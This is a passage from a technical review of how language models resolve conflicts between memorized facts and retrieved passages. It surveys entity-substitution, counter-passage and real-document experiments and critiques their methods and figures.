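The two models also differ on unaltered passages. On Natural Questions, RAG gave an answer that appeared in none of its five passages 20.2% of the time, and Fusion-in-Decoder did so 3.4% of the time with 100 passages. When the passages lacked the correct answer, these shares rose to 42.1% and 17.1%. Only 11.2% of RAG's answers from outside the passages were correct in those cases, and 21.3% of Fusion-in-Decoder's, so memory usually did not supply the answer that retrieval had missed.

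A reader with a low memorization ratio can still misread its passages. Chen and colleagues also kept the original answer in place and changed the sentence around it, for instance to say that the Buffalo Bills "did not win" their division in 1995. The reader should then stop answering "1995" when asked when the Bills last won it. With 100 passages, and every sentence containing the answer negated, it still gave the original answer 71% of the time. It almost never gave that answer once the name or date was gone from the passages, so it was probably copying a suitable entity from the text and ignoring the negation.

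### Passages that mention the answer without supporting it

Answer recall counts a passage as useful if it contains the answer string. But many TriviaQA passages contain the string without answering the question, and a reader model trained on one of them still has to supply the answer from memory. So a training set with high answer recall can still include examples that encourage memorization.

Li and colleagues call such examples *context noise*. Their definition covers cases where the model has to give an answer that the passage doesn't imply, or ignore a passage that does imply the answer. They fine-tuned PaLM 62B and the largest T5 on four versions of their training data, none of which included altered passages. They measured controllability, again on TriviaQA questions that all their models could answer unaided.

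| Training data, from most to least noise | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer required, whatever the passage | 15% | 37% |
| Passages containing the answer count as relevant | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Stricter check, and no TriviaQA examples | 52% | 69% |

(The paper's own caption gives the noise as increasing down the rows, but its text makes clear that the first row has the most.)

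Controllability more than tripled for PaLM and nearly doubled for T5, but the steps don't all test passage quality alone, because the second row also changes the target answers. From that row on, if a passage is irrelevant, the model learns to give the answer it already gave without a passage and to add that the passage is irrelevant. It still practises answering from memory, but it no longer has to produce a fact that was in neither the passage nor its memory. Li and colleagues believe that having to produce such facts teaches models to ignore passages.

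The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the check on the passages. That change adds 13 points for PaLM but only 3 for T5. The last step removes the noisy TriviaQA passages, but it also removes the models' training on TriviaQA questions, and the test is drawn from TriviaQA. Part of that gain could therefore come from the models having had less chance to memorize TriviaQA answers.

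Even when fine-tuned on the least noisy passages, PaLM gave the answer in the altered passage only about half the time. It had already learned these well-known facts from its general training text, and fine-tuning on cleaner passages doesn't remove that knowledge.

### The cost of always having a good passage

If training on passages without the answer makes a model rely on memory, training on good passages should make it rely on the text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this in *Information Abundance Paradox* with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents per question. None, four or all eight documents came from the question's field, so the relevance of the text changed while its amount stayed roughly the same.

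Models trained on more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse without documents, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer. That last result would count as a success in an entity-substitution experiment, because the model follows a passage that contradicts its memorized answer. The weaker performance without documents suggests that these models had also stored less in their weights.

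Uzunoglu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can happen. Let *I*ₖ(*ρ*) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below *ρ*, when the model sees *k* tokens of context. Then for any longer context *m*,

*I*ₘ(*ρ*) ≤ *I*ₖ(*ρ*),

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text and do what the other model does. The result shows that a model with more context can manage with less stored information, not that training will actually make it store less. For that, they rely on their experiments. When training passages were informative, more of the pressure to change fell on the model's attention modules, which move information between parts of the text, and less on the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts.

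Li and colleagues found that models trained only on relevant passages followed altered passages more often than models with noisy training. But the first group, which had never seen an irrelevant passage in training, was also the most likely of all the models to take an answer from a passage that was on topic but didn't answer the question.

For this reason, some developers include bad passages on purpose. *RAFT* (2024) trained a model on a correct document mixed with four irrelevant ones, and found that it did better if about a fifth of the training examples lacked the correct document. *RA-DIT* (2023) trained a model to answer correctly even when given wrongly retrieved text, so that it would fall back on its own knowledge. Both aim to improve accuracy on real questions, where memory and documents usually agree. But on an altered passage, the same training could raise the memorization ratio.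 Bhushan and colleagues argue that the method in *RAFT* produces the conditional memorization bias they describe, because each question appears either always with its correct document or always without it.

### When only some of the passages are altered

Real search results often mix old and new information, so Chen and colleagues took the reader trained on 100 passages and replaced the answer in only some of the passages that mentioned it. When they altered a random half of these passages, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% of the time on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the shares were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the reader uses its memory to decide between conflicting passages.

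A rough calculation suggests that memory explains less of the original answer's two-to-one lead than it seems to. Suppose the reader copied its answer from one passage and memory played no part in the choice. Half the time, it would copy from an unaltered passage and give the original answer. The other half, it would behave as it does when every passage is altered, giving the substitute 64.5% of the time on Natural Questions. It would then give the original answer about 51% of the time overall and the substitute 32%. The observed 52% and 25% are not far off, and much of the lead arises because the reader often misses the substitute even when every passage is altered. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives 52% and 26%, so there the reader favours the original answer clearly more than copying would predict.

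Answer overlap is a better test of whether memory is involved. With half the passages altered, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 70.9% for questions with answer overlap and 61.8% for those without, which is close to the 59% that copying alone would produce on the questions without overlap. Memory from question-answering training therefore seems to raise the ratio modestly, by about nine points. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 81.4% with overlap and 75.3% without. The preference that remains without overlap could come from facts T5 learned before this training, or from edits that made the altered passages less convincing.

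The reader also gives some passages far more weight than others. Altering a random quarter of the passages containing the answer changed its response in about 8% of cases, but altering the top quarter by retrieval score or attention changed it in about 30%. Chen and colleagues also altered every passage except the one that received the most attention. On Natural Questions, about sixteen passages then supported the substitute and one supported the original answer, yet the reader gave the original answer 41% of the time and the substitute 33%. With three unaltered passages, it gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute 12%. Correcting most of the documents in a collection may therefore not correct the reader's answer if the passages it weights most are still out of date.

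The reader's confidence is a weak sign of such a conflict. When half the passages were altered, its confidence in the correct answer fell in only 49.7% of the Natural Questions examples, no more than chance, and in 70.4% of the TriviaQA examples. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to detect sets of passages in which half were altered. It was right 98.6% of the time on these sets, but did badly on conflicts between genuine passages that supported different readings of the same question.

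## Are models stubborn, or are the edited passages unconvincing?

After an entity substitution, other details in the passage still point to the old answer. Xie and colleagues argued in 2023 that these details may explain why models in earlier studies so often gave their memorized answers. In their example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the sentence still places the Washington Monument in that capital. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The country and the monument both suggest Washington, and a model that detects the mismatch may ignore the passage.

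If this objection is right, the experiments partly measure how models handle damaged text, which is rare in real document collections. But the text was still readable enough for human graders to find the substitute in 82% of Longpre and colleagues' corpus-substituted passages.

### Writing the passage instead of editing it

Xie and colleagues replaced the edited passage with a *coherent counter-passage*, written from scratch to support the substitute answer. They tested eight models on PopQA and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts. They built each example in three steps:

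1. The model answers closed-book, writes out the background to its answer, and has to give the same answer again after reading it. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, it might name Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded the company.
2. The researchers choose a substitute, such as Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT writes a passage to support it. On PopQA, the substitute is another entity of the same type if the model's answer was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. On StrategyQA, it is the opposite verdict.
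3. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks that the background supports the model's answer and that the counter-passage supports the substitute. In a hand check of 200 examples, this model was 99% accurate.

This filtering left 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna 33B. The check on the counter-passages alone removed half of the questions that remained for Vicuna 33B at that point.

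Xie and colleagues also edited passages. They took background text that the model had written and replaced every exact mention of the correct answer with a random entity of the same type. Leftover clues are a bigger problem here than in the original experiments, because the model wrote the rest of the passage to support the original answer.

### Results for eight models

The models kept to their memorized answers when an edited PopQA passage was their only evidence, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In both the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, the larger model did so more often than the smaller one. Xie and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences.

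The same models mostly gave the substitute when the counter-passages were coherent. The table shows their memorization ratios when all the evidence supported the substitute and when equal numbers of passages supported the substitute and the memorized answer. Some of the additional passages came from Wikipedia instead of a model.

| Model | PopQA, two counter-passages | PopQA, one passage per side | PopQA, two per side | StrategyQA, two counter-passages |
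|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 13.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.3% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.7% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 32.1% |

In the first column, at most 1.8% of replies were "Uncertain", so the ratios are close to the actual shares of memorized answers. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its memorized answer despite a counter-passage. They traced 34 to ambiguous passages, suggestive questions or common sense that is hard to override. The models were less receptive on StrategyQA, where the two Vicuna models often kept their original answer. StrategyQA questions require inference, so a model may have missed what the passages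 implied.

With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memorized answer. But a model with no memory of the fact would presumably choose each side about half the time, so the rise alone doesn't show a bias. ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B chose the counter-passage slightly more than half the time, five models had ratios between 51.7% and 58.4%, and only GPT-4 clearly favoured its memorized answer. The evidence for a bias is stronger with two passages on each side, where all eight models were above 50%.

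The way the passages were selected may explain some of this preference. The first step kept only backgrounds that had led the same model to its memorized answer, while the counter-passages did not have to pass a similar test. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. The ratio for Llama 2 7B was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when the counter-passage came first. GPT-4's ratio stayed between 60.9% and 62.7% in every order.

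Models showed the same general pattern on ConflictBank, a larger collection with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), they were very receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that matched their own beliefs.

### What else changes when the passage is rewritten

Xie and colleagues attribute the contrast between edited passages and written counter-passages to coherence, but the two also differ in accuracy. An edited passage gives a random entity as the answer, whereas a counter-passage gives the correct answer whenever the model's memory was wrong. Llama 2 7B answered 75.9% of the PopQA questions incorrectly, so many of its counter-passages were probably accurate. A model may abandon a wrong answer more readily than a correct one.

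However, whether the memorized answers were true can't explain the whole result. GPT-4 was right on about half of the questions. Even if every memorized answer it gave came from that half, its ratio there would be only about 17% with two counter-passages. The same calculation gives about 11% for Llama 2 7B. Both figures assume that the checks removed right and wrong answers at similar rates.

The counter-passages are also more explicit. For a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France, the counter-passage opens by naming Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital. The next two sentences restate the claim and cite the French government's website. The edited sentence about London mentions only in passing that it is the capital. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model given an outdated text and a correction was much more likely to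 use the correction if it explicitly named the question it answered. The model adopted false corrections nearly as readily as true ones.

Models may follow an explicit claim even without a supporting argument. The false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test had none, yet four of the five models followed them in 94.0% to 98.7% of cases for the facts the models were most certain of. But those sentences also contained few details that pointed to the original answer, so the result is compatible with the objection that edited passages are unconvincing.

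Supporting text matters more when the model also sees evidence for its memorized answer. When ChatGPT saw a full passage for each answer, it chose the substitute 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when Xie and colleagues cut the passage for the substitute down to the bare answer. When they instead cut down the passage for the memorized answer, the rate hardly changed, at 54.9%. A bare answer contains no incoherent details, so the drop must have another cause, such as the answer's brevity or the lack of supporting evidence.

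The best evidence in the study that a passage's form affects which side ChatGPT takes comes from StrategyQA. The researchers took the passage that ChatGPT had relied on and presented the same facts as separate pieces of evidence, which the model had to combine itself. They left the opposing passage whole. ChatGPT then switched to the opposing side in 38.2% of examples.

Other studies also suggest that coherence is only part of the explanation. The false science passages in FaithEval were coherent, but GPT-4o chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. A model can also learn to follow edited text despite the leftovers from the original text. One of the readers that Chen and colleagues trained on 50 passages per question had a memorization ratio of 0.4% on an edited passage.

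### Coherent text and plant biology

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with a bare false statement and with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim. The passage increased the share of answers taken from the context in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. For the base Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 39% to 97%. The GPT-2 models already followed the bare statement at least 88% of the time, so their share could not rise much. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models took their answer from the context in at least 90% of cases. Three of the four exceptions were the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, at 71% to 76%.

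This shows that coherent supporting text persuades very different models. It doesn't show why edited passages fail, because the coherent text was compared with a single sentence instead of a passage full of leftover details from the original. The coherent text was also longer and gave the model more reasons to accept the claim.

To test the effect of extra text alone, Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. They also tried a list of true statements about the capitals of other countries. These tests covered only world capitals, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the fluent passage, which covered six kinds of fact. The table shows how often the Pythia models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one.

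| Pythia model | No added text | 128 tokens on plant cells | 128 tokens on other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 93% | 70% |
| 410 million | 89% | 90% | 49% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 70% | 52% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 93% | 41% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 81% | 36% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 62% | 31% |

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, an irrelevant paragraph raised the share from 29% to 93%. The paragraph offers no evidence about capitals, so it can't have made the claim more convincing. When the statement instead said that the capital was *not* London, for example, and the same paragraph followed, the model still preferred the false capital 64% of the time. So some of what counts as following the passage is just repeating a name from it.

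The position of the paragraph also mattered. The 2.8-billion-parameter model preferred the false capital 92.5% of the time when the paragraph came between the statement and the question, but only 40.7% when it came before both. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a preference for recent text would be hard to reconcile with this result, because it would favour a statement placed immediately before the question.

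Outside the Pythia family, the plant paragraph often had the opposite effect. It reduced the preference for the false capital by 28.2 points in the post-trained Qwen3 4B and by 38.8 points in the base Ministral-3 3B. But it increased the preference by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ministral-3. Extra length therefore can't explain why coherent text increased that preference in all 31 models.

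Repetition is a better candidate. Stating the false capital twice, with no other text, brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%, and further repetitions added little. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found a related effect inside Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers replaced a medical treatment with "toaster" in a text about clinical evidence, then used a simple classifier to track how the model represented the word. After about six mentions, the model consistently represented "toaster" as a real treatment. Random sentences from clinical trials of about the same total length did not have this effect. This case study covered one word and measured internal representations rather than answers.

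One of the added texts comes close to testing the leftover details themselves. It is a Wikipedia description of the country with the capital's name removed, so it still points to the true capital. Fouilhé and colleagues report in their main text that longer descriptions made nearly all the Pythia models less likely to give the false capital, but their appendix says the descriptions had no apparent influence. None of these studies included a decisive test, which would rewrite only the leftover details in an edited passage and keep its length, its explicitness and the number of times it names the substitute the same.

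### True passages that correct wrong answers

Another way to avoid damaged passages is to use real ones. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, asked questions closed-book and kept only those that the model got wrong. They then repeated each question with a real passage that contained the correct answer, which is the situation retrieval systems are largely built for. In one example, the model's closed-book answer was that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the passage gave the correct disease, cholera.

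The questions came from six datasets in the format of the 2019 reading competition, including Natural Questions and NewsQA. To identify wrong answers, Kortukov and colleagues used a model that compares the meanings of answers. They also removed answers that the passage did not contradict. The table shows how often two of the models answered correctly without a passage, and how often they kept a wrong answer after reading one.

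| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: correct closed-book | Llama 2 7B: kept wrong answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo: correct closed-book | GPT-3.5 Turbo: kept wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44% | 1.4% | 66% | 1.7% |
| SQuAD | 31% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.1% |
| NewsQA | 16% | 0.8% | 17% | 0.5% |
| TriviaQA | 66% | 3.4% | 89% | 12.0% |
| SearchQA | 73% | 2.2% | 90% | 5.4% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 1.3% | 43% | 1.3% |

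These rates are far below the 20% and 75% that Longpre and colleagues reported for their two readers. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore a conflicting document is not a significant practical problem. Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer from the passage 77.0% of the time on average. The automatic scoring counted the remaining 21.3% of its answers as wrong in some other way. In a hand check of 100 such answers from another model, Mixtral 8x7B, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were actually correct.

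But the passages are only one of several things that changed. These models had no special training on the test questions, and their prompts told them to answer from the context. Many of their wrong answers, especially on NewsQA, may also have been guesses, which a passage can override more easily than memorized answers. The models kept their wrong answers most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, where they had memorized the most answers. One possible reason is that mistakes on familiar subjects are harder to override. Another is that both datasets take their passages from search results, which do not always support the answer clearly.

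### When the old answer is still in the text

In the few cases where models kept a wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the passage. Asked who the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show was, for example, a model kept its original answer, Beyoncé, although the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. When Llama 2 7B kept a wrong answer, the passage contained that answer 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts. Its presence made the model 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep the answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, the difference was 21.4 points.

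Kortukov and colleagues then edited the prompts to test whether the old answer was the cause. Adding that answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that stayed wrong from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions and from 0.4% to 12.0% on SQuAD. The average effect was 7.9 points for Llama 2 7B and 4.8 points for Llama 2 70B. They report no matching test with a random name, so any stray name just before the question could produce some of the effect.

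Partly blanking out the old answer where it occurred in the passage had a smaller effect. On Natural Questions, the share of kept answers fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the share of correct answers did not rise. The model apparently had trouble reading these passages anyway, and gave a different wrong answer instead.

Entity substitution can't detect this problem because it removes the old answer from the passage. Real updated documents often keep the old answer as history, which makes them harder to follow in this respect than edited passages. Using FreshQA, a set of questions with regularly updated answers, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's own answer on the source web page for 23% to 34% of the questions whose answers change over time. Of those answers, 44% to 62% were wrong. So for roughly 10% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model, the page with the correct answer also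 contained the model's wrong one.

### Evidence from a real search

The study of real documents assumed that the search always returned a correct passage. In practice, the passage may be outdated and the model's memory more recent. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes such passages, which were true at their date and come from either real Wikipedia revisions or dated templates. The model may also be uncertain before it reads any passage, because, as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out, training text can contain several versions of a fact that changes or is in dispute.

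Search results may also fail to settle the question. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, which pairs claims from seven fact-checking sites with evidence from the web. Half of the automatically retrieved evidence had no clear position on the claim or was insufficient to judge it.

They tested Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had to label each claim "True", "False" or "None", and measured how far the evidence moved each label's probability. If the probability changes from *p* to *p′*, the change is

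Δ = (*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) if it rises, and Δ = (*p′* − *p*) / *p* if it falls.

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as 0.5 because it covers half the available distance. The final score averages the changes for the three labels, counting each as positive if it goes in the direction the evidence supports. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the evidence moved the model in the wrong direction overall.

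Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two artificial datasets, CounterFact and Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA. On both artificial datasets, evidence against a claim often produced negative scores, most strongly on ConflictQA, even though its counter-passages are coherent. On DRUID, negative scores were rare, but supporting evidence also moved the models less. The artificial tests therefore seem to overstate both how often models resist real evidence and how often they fully accept it.

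No single property of the text predicted the scores on DRUID well. Llama was somewhat less likely to follow long passages that contradicted the claim, whereas ChatGPT tended to follow the longer passage in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The source of the evidence was a better predictor. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from fact-checking articles, which tend to use assertive language and address the claim directly.

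## Which facts, replacements and question wordings change the outcome?

Most of the figures so far are averages over many altered passages. The same model can follow one passage but not the next, depending on which name replaces the answer, how well the model has memorized the original fact, and how the experimenter words the question.

### Famous and obscure substitutes

Longpre and colleagues used popularity substitution to test the effect of fame. They gave the T5 reader trained on Natural Questions the five altered copies of each question, which differ only in how well known the substitute is, and compared its answers with the gap in popularity between the original and the substitute. On training questions, and on development questions with answer overlap, the reader gave the substitute more often when the substitute was more popular. When the substitute was obscure, the reader more often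 gave the original answer or one that matched neither. On questions without answer overlap, popularity had little relation to which answer the reader gave.

The results fit better with competition between the substitute and the memorized answer than with familiar names simply being easier to generate. A familiar substitute competes better than an unfamiliar one when the reader has memorized the original answer, but familiarity should matter less when there is little to compete with. If familiar names were just easier to generate, they should also help on questions without overlap, where the reader has to write the same kinds of names.

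It is less clear which of the two names causes the effect. A large gap in popularity can mean that the substitute is famous or that the original is obscure, and the model has probably memorized obscure originals less well. Comparing the five copies of each question would settle this, since they share the same original, but Longpre and colleagues did not report that comparison.

With capital cities, fame had the opposite effect. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a sentence naming a false capital for a country, then asked for that country's capital. The more often the false capital appeared in the training text, the less often the models gave it as their answer. For example, they were less likely to answer "Beijing" when it was the false capital than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia, when that was.

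One possible reason is that a model has read many times that Beijing is the capital of China, which makes Beijing a less plausible capital of Poland. It has read much less about Palikir. John Wayne's fame doesn't tie him to one role in the same way, so a model may accept his name more readily in an unfamiliar one. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also differ in that one used full passages and a reader trained on question answering, while the other used single sentences and models without that training.

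### Replacing a number with a name

Longpre and colleagues also used type-swap substitution, which puts an answer of the wrong type into the passage, such as an organization in place of a date. The reader was more likely to follow the passage if the original answer was a person, a place or an organization than if it was a date or a number. It favored the original answer most strongly when a name replaced a date or number, giving it rather than the replacement at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

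The 83% comes from a table of memorization ratios, although the paper's text describes it as how often the model gave the original answer. The ratio leaves out answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, so the model may have given the original answer much less than 83% of the time.

The result still shows that the reader is sensitive to whether a substitute fits the question. A "when" question needs a date, and "the United Nations" cannot be one. A "who" question is less restrictive, because the answer to "who won" can be a person, a team or a country. This may be why the reader gave the substitute as its answer more often when one type of name replaced another than when a number replaced a name. Training on thousands of "when" questions could have taught the reader to answer them with dates, so it need not have evaluated the whole passage.

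However, on questions without answer overlap, where the reader had less chance to memorize the answer, the memorization ratio stayed low for every combination of types. This suggests that an implausible passage isn't enough by itself to make the reader give a memorized answer.

The plausibility of the passage also affects newer models. For instance, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, and it did this much more often when the conflicting passage was implausible than when it was plausible.

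### From a small error to an absurd one

Type-swap substitution compares sensible answers with nonsensical ones, while *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varies the size of the error in steps. It uses over 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. It multiplies doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moves years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, it makes three changes. Miami, for example, becomes Fort Lauderdale (slight), the invented "Marisole" (significant) or "Miameme" (comical).

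Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. In one example, the question was the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted documents that gave the dose as 30 mg or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The trend holds only on average, since GPT-4o accepted 45 mg here but rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer.

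How often a model adopts false values on average therefore depends on which errors the experimenters chose. When the model's unaided answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Both rates would probably have been higher if the test had used only small errors, and lower if it had used only absurd ones.

Another problem with the comical names is that they can reveal the originals. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the wrong name for a tennis player's doubles partner. When a document named the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct name, Sandy Gumulya. For another question, its unaided answer was Kharkiv, but it answered Simferopol when the document said "Simpsonsopolis". The model had apparently worked out the correct names from the distorted ones, or found them elsewhere in the documents. In both cases,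 it rejected the altered name without returning to its unaided answer.

GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and some of them are also faulty. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.

By contrast, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that the more similar in meaning the true answer and its replacement were, the more often models gave the true answer. It measured similarity with word vectors and sorted the examples into ten groups. At the highest similarity, Pythia 6.9B gave the true answer in almost 45% of cases. Larger models gave it more often than smaller ones, even when similarity was low.

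These results may be compatible if similarity to the original answer makes a substitute both more believable, which favours the passage, and easier to confuse with the original, which favours memory. *Competition of Mechanisms* counted which of two words a model predicted. Wu and colleagues had chat models answer questions from a document, and most of the answers were numbers. Although 45 is closer in value to 30 than 300 is, it doesn't look more like 30, so confusion may matter less in their experiment. Plausibility and similarity are different properties, and an experiment that reports only that the substitute was "of the same type" controls neither precisely.

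### Countries that models have read about more often

The original fact also affects the outcome. Yu and colleagues expected models to answer with the memorized capital more often when the country appeared more often in the training text. They used Pythia models because Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public. They could therefore count how often each country and city appeared in its 210 million documents, and how often a country and its capital appeared in the same document.

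Yu and colleagues combined every country with every false capital, which gave 62,992 prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They then sorted the countries into ten groups of about 25 by how often each appeared in the training text. Models gave the memorized capital more often for the more frequent countries. As model size increased, the preference for the memorized capital appeared first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. GPT-2 models showed the same pattern, although Yu and colleagues had to estimate the frequencies from the Pile instead of GPT-2's own training text.

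Part of this trend must reflect what the models know, since the prompts included every country, even those whose capital the model couldn't name unaided. Models also often gave neither of the two cities. The paper reports that they gave one of the two at least 80% of the time, but its figures for Pythia 1.4B are 43% memorized capitals and 26% false ones, which leaves 31% for other answers.

Yu and colleagues also searched Pythia 1.4B for attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another, that help produce the memorized answer. They found one that pushed the model towards the memorized capital. When they reversed and weakened its output, the model gave the false capital 86.2% of the time and the memorized one only 4%. The rate was now about the same for countries mentioned often and those mentioned rarely, so the effect of frequency in this model seems to depend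 largely on how strongly such components retrieve the memorized fact. However, the head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same change made both memorized and substitute answers less common on a broader set of facts.

### The check on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the frequency test on the 31 models whose results by size appear above. Because most companies don't publish their training text, the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They counted a model as showing the pattern if its rate of memorized answers had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with country frequency and was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

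Seventeen models met both conditions, including every Pythia model except the smallest. Seven showed a weaker version of the pattern, and seven did not show it. The table gives the share of memorized capitals for some of the models.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most frequent tenth | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 5.8% | 29.3% | 54.7% | 0.64 |
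| Pythia 2.8B | 18.2% | 76.5% | 80.2% | 0.51 |
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 37.7% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 8.6% | 24.2% | 41.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 25.3% | 31.8% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B, post-trained | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 14B, instruction-tuned | 62.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

The rate for Pythia 2.8B rises steeply over the four rarest groups and then stays between 72% and 83%, which suggests that moderate familiarity with a country is enough. The rate for Pythia 12B keeps rising through most of the range. This model can probably name nearly all the capitals in the more frequent half, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

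Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for why the correlation disappears in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Qwen3 had 120 times as much training data as Pythia, so it may have stored even rare countries firmly enough that further mentions make no difference. In that case, frequency would matter only for facts that a model hasn't fully learned. Alternatively, their frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training text.

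Neither explanation is enough on its own. The smaller base Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on the same amount of data, yet their correlations range from 0.58 to 0.72. More data could explain the difference only if larger models also retain more of their training data. If all sizes were trained on the same text, a poor estimate of frequency should have weakened the correlations in the smaller models too.

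Another, simpler explanation for some of the exceptions is that the rates had little room to change. Post-trained Qwen3 14B almost never gives the memorized capital in this test, so its rate can't fall any further for rare countries. GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and post-trained Qwen3 1.7B also have low rates throughout. The instruction-tuned Ministral-3 14B gives the memorized capital more than 90% of the time in most groups, which leaves little room for a rise. The best evidence against a general frequency effect comes from the base Qwen3 14B, whose rates of 21% to 32% could have moved in either direction but showed no upward trend.

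A model's confidence may be a more direct measure than how often a country's name appears in text. Wu and colleagues recorded the probability a model assigned to its answer when it had no document, then checked whether it adopted the document's answer instead. On all six sets of questions, models adopted the document's answer more often when they had been less confident. This measure doesn't require access to the training text, and it allows for a model having learned a rare fact well.

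### The same fact in another language

A multilingual model may recall a fact in one language but not in another, so changing the language can vary the memory while keeping the fact and the model the same. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in 13 languages. One set of questions measured recall of facts about countries. Another gave a false statement about a well-known person, such as that George Washington lives in India, then asked where that person lives.

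Models recalled facts relatively well in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, but followed the false statements less often in these languages. Llama 3 70B, for example, replied in English that a statement about Washington was wrong and that he had lived in the United States. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that stronger recall makes models less likely to follow the context.

The four languages share the Latin alphabet, which Aggarwal and colleagues think helps models use facts they learned in English. It may also help models recognize the person. When asked in Hindi where Dijon is, Llama 3 70B confused the French city with Rio de Janeiro. A model that doesn't recognize "George Washington" in another script has no basis for rejecting the statement that he lives in India. The test also doesn't always involve a clear contradiction, because the statement says where a long-dead person lives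 now. A model that responds by pointing out that the person is dead fails the test.

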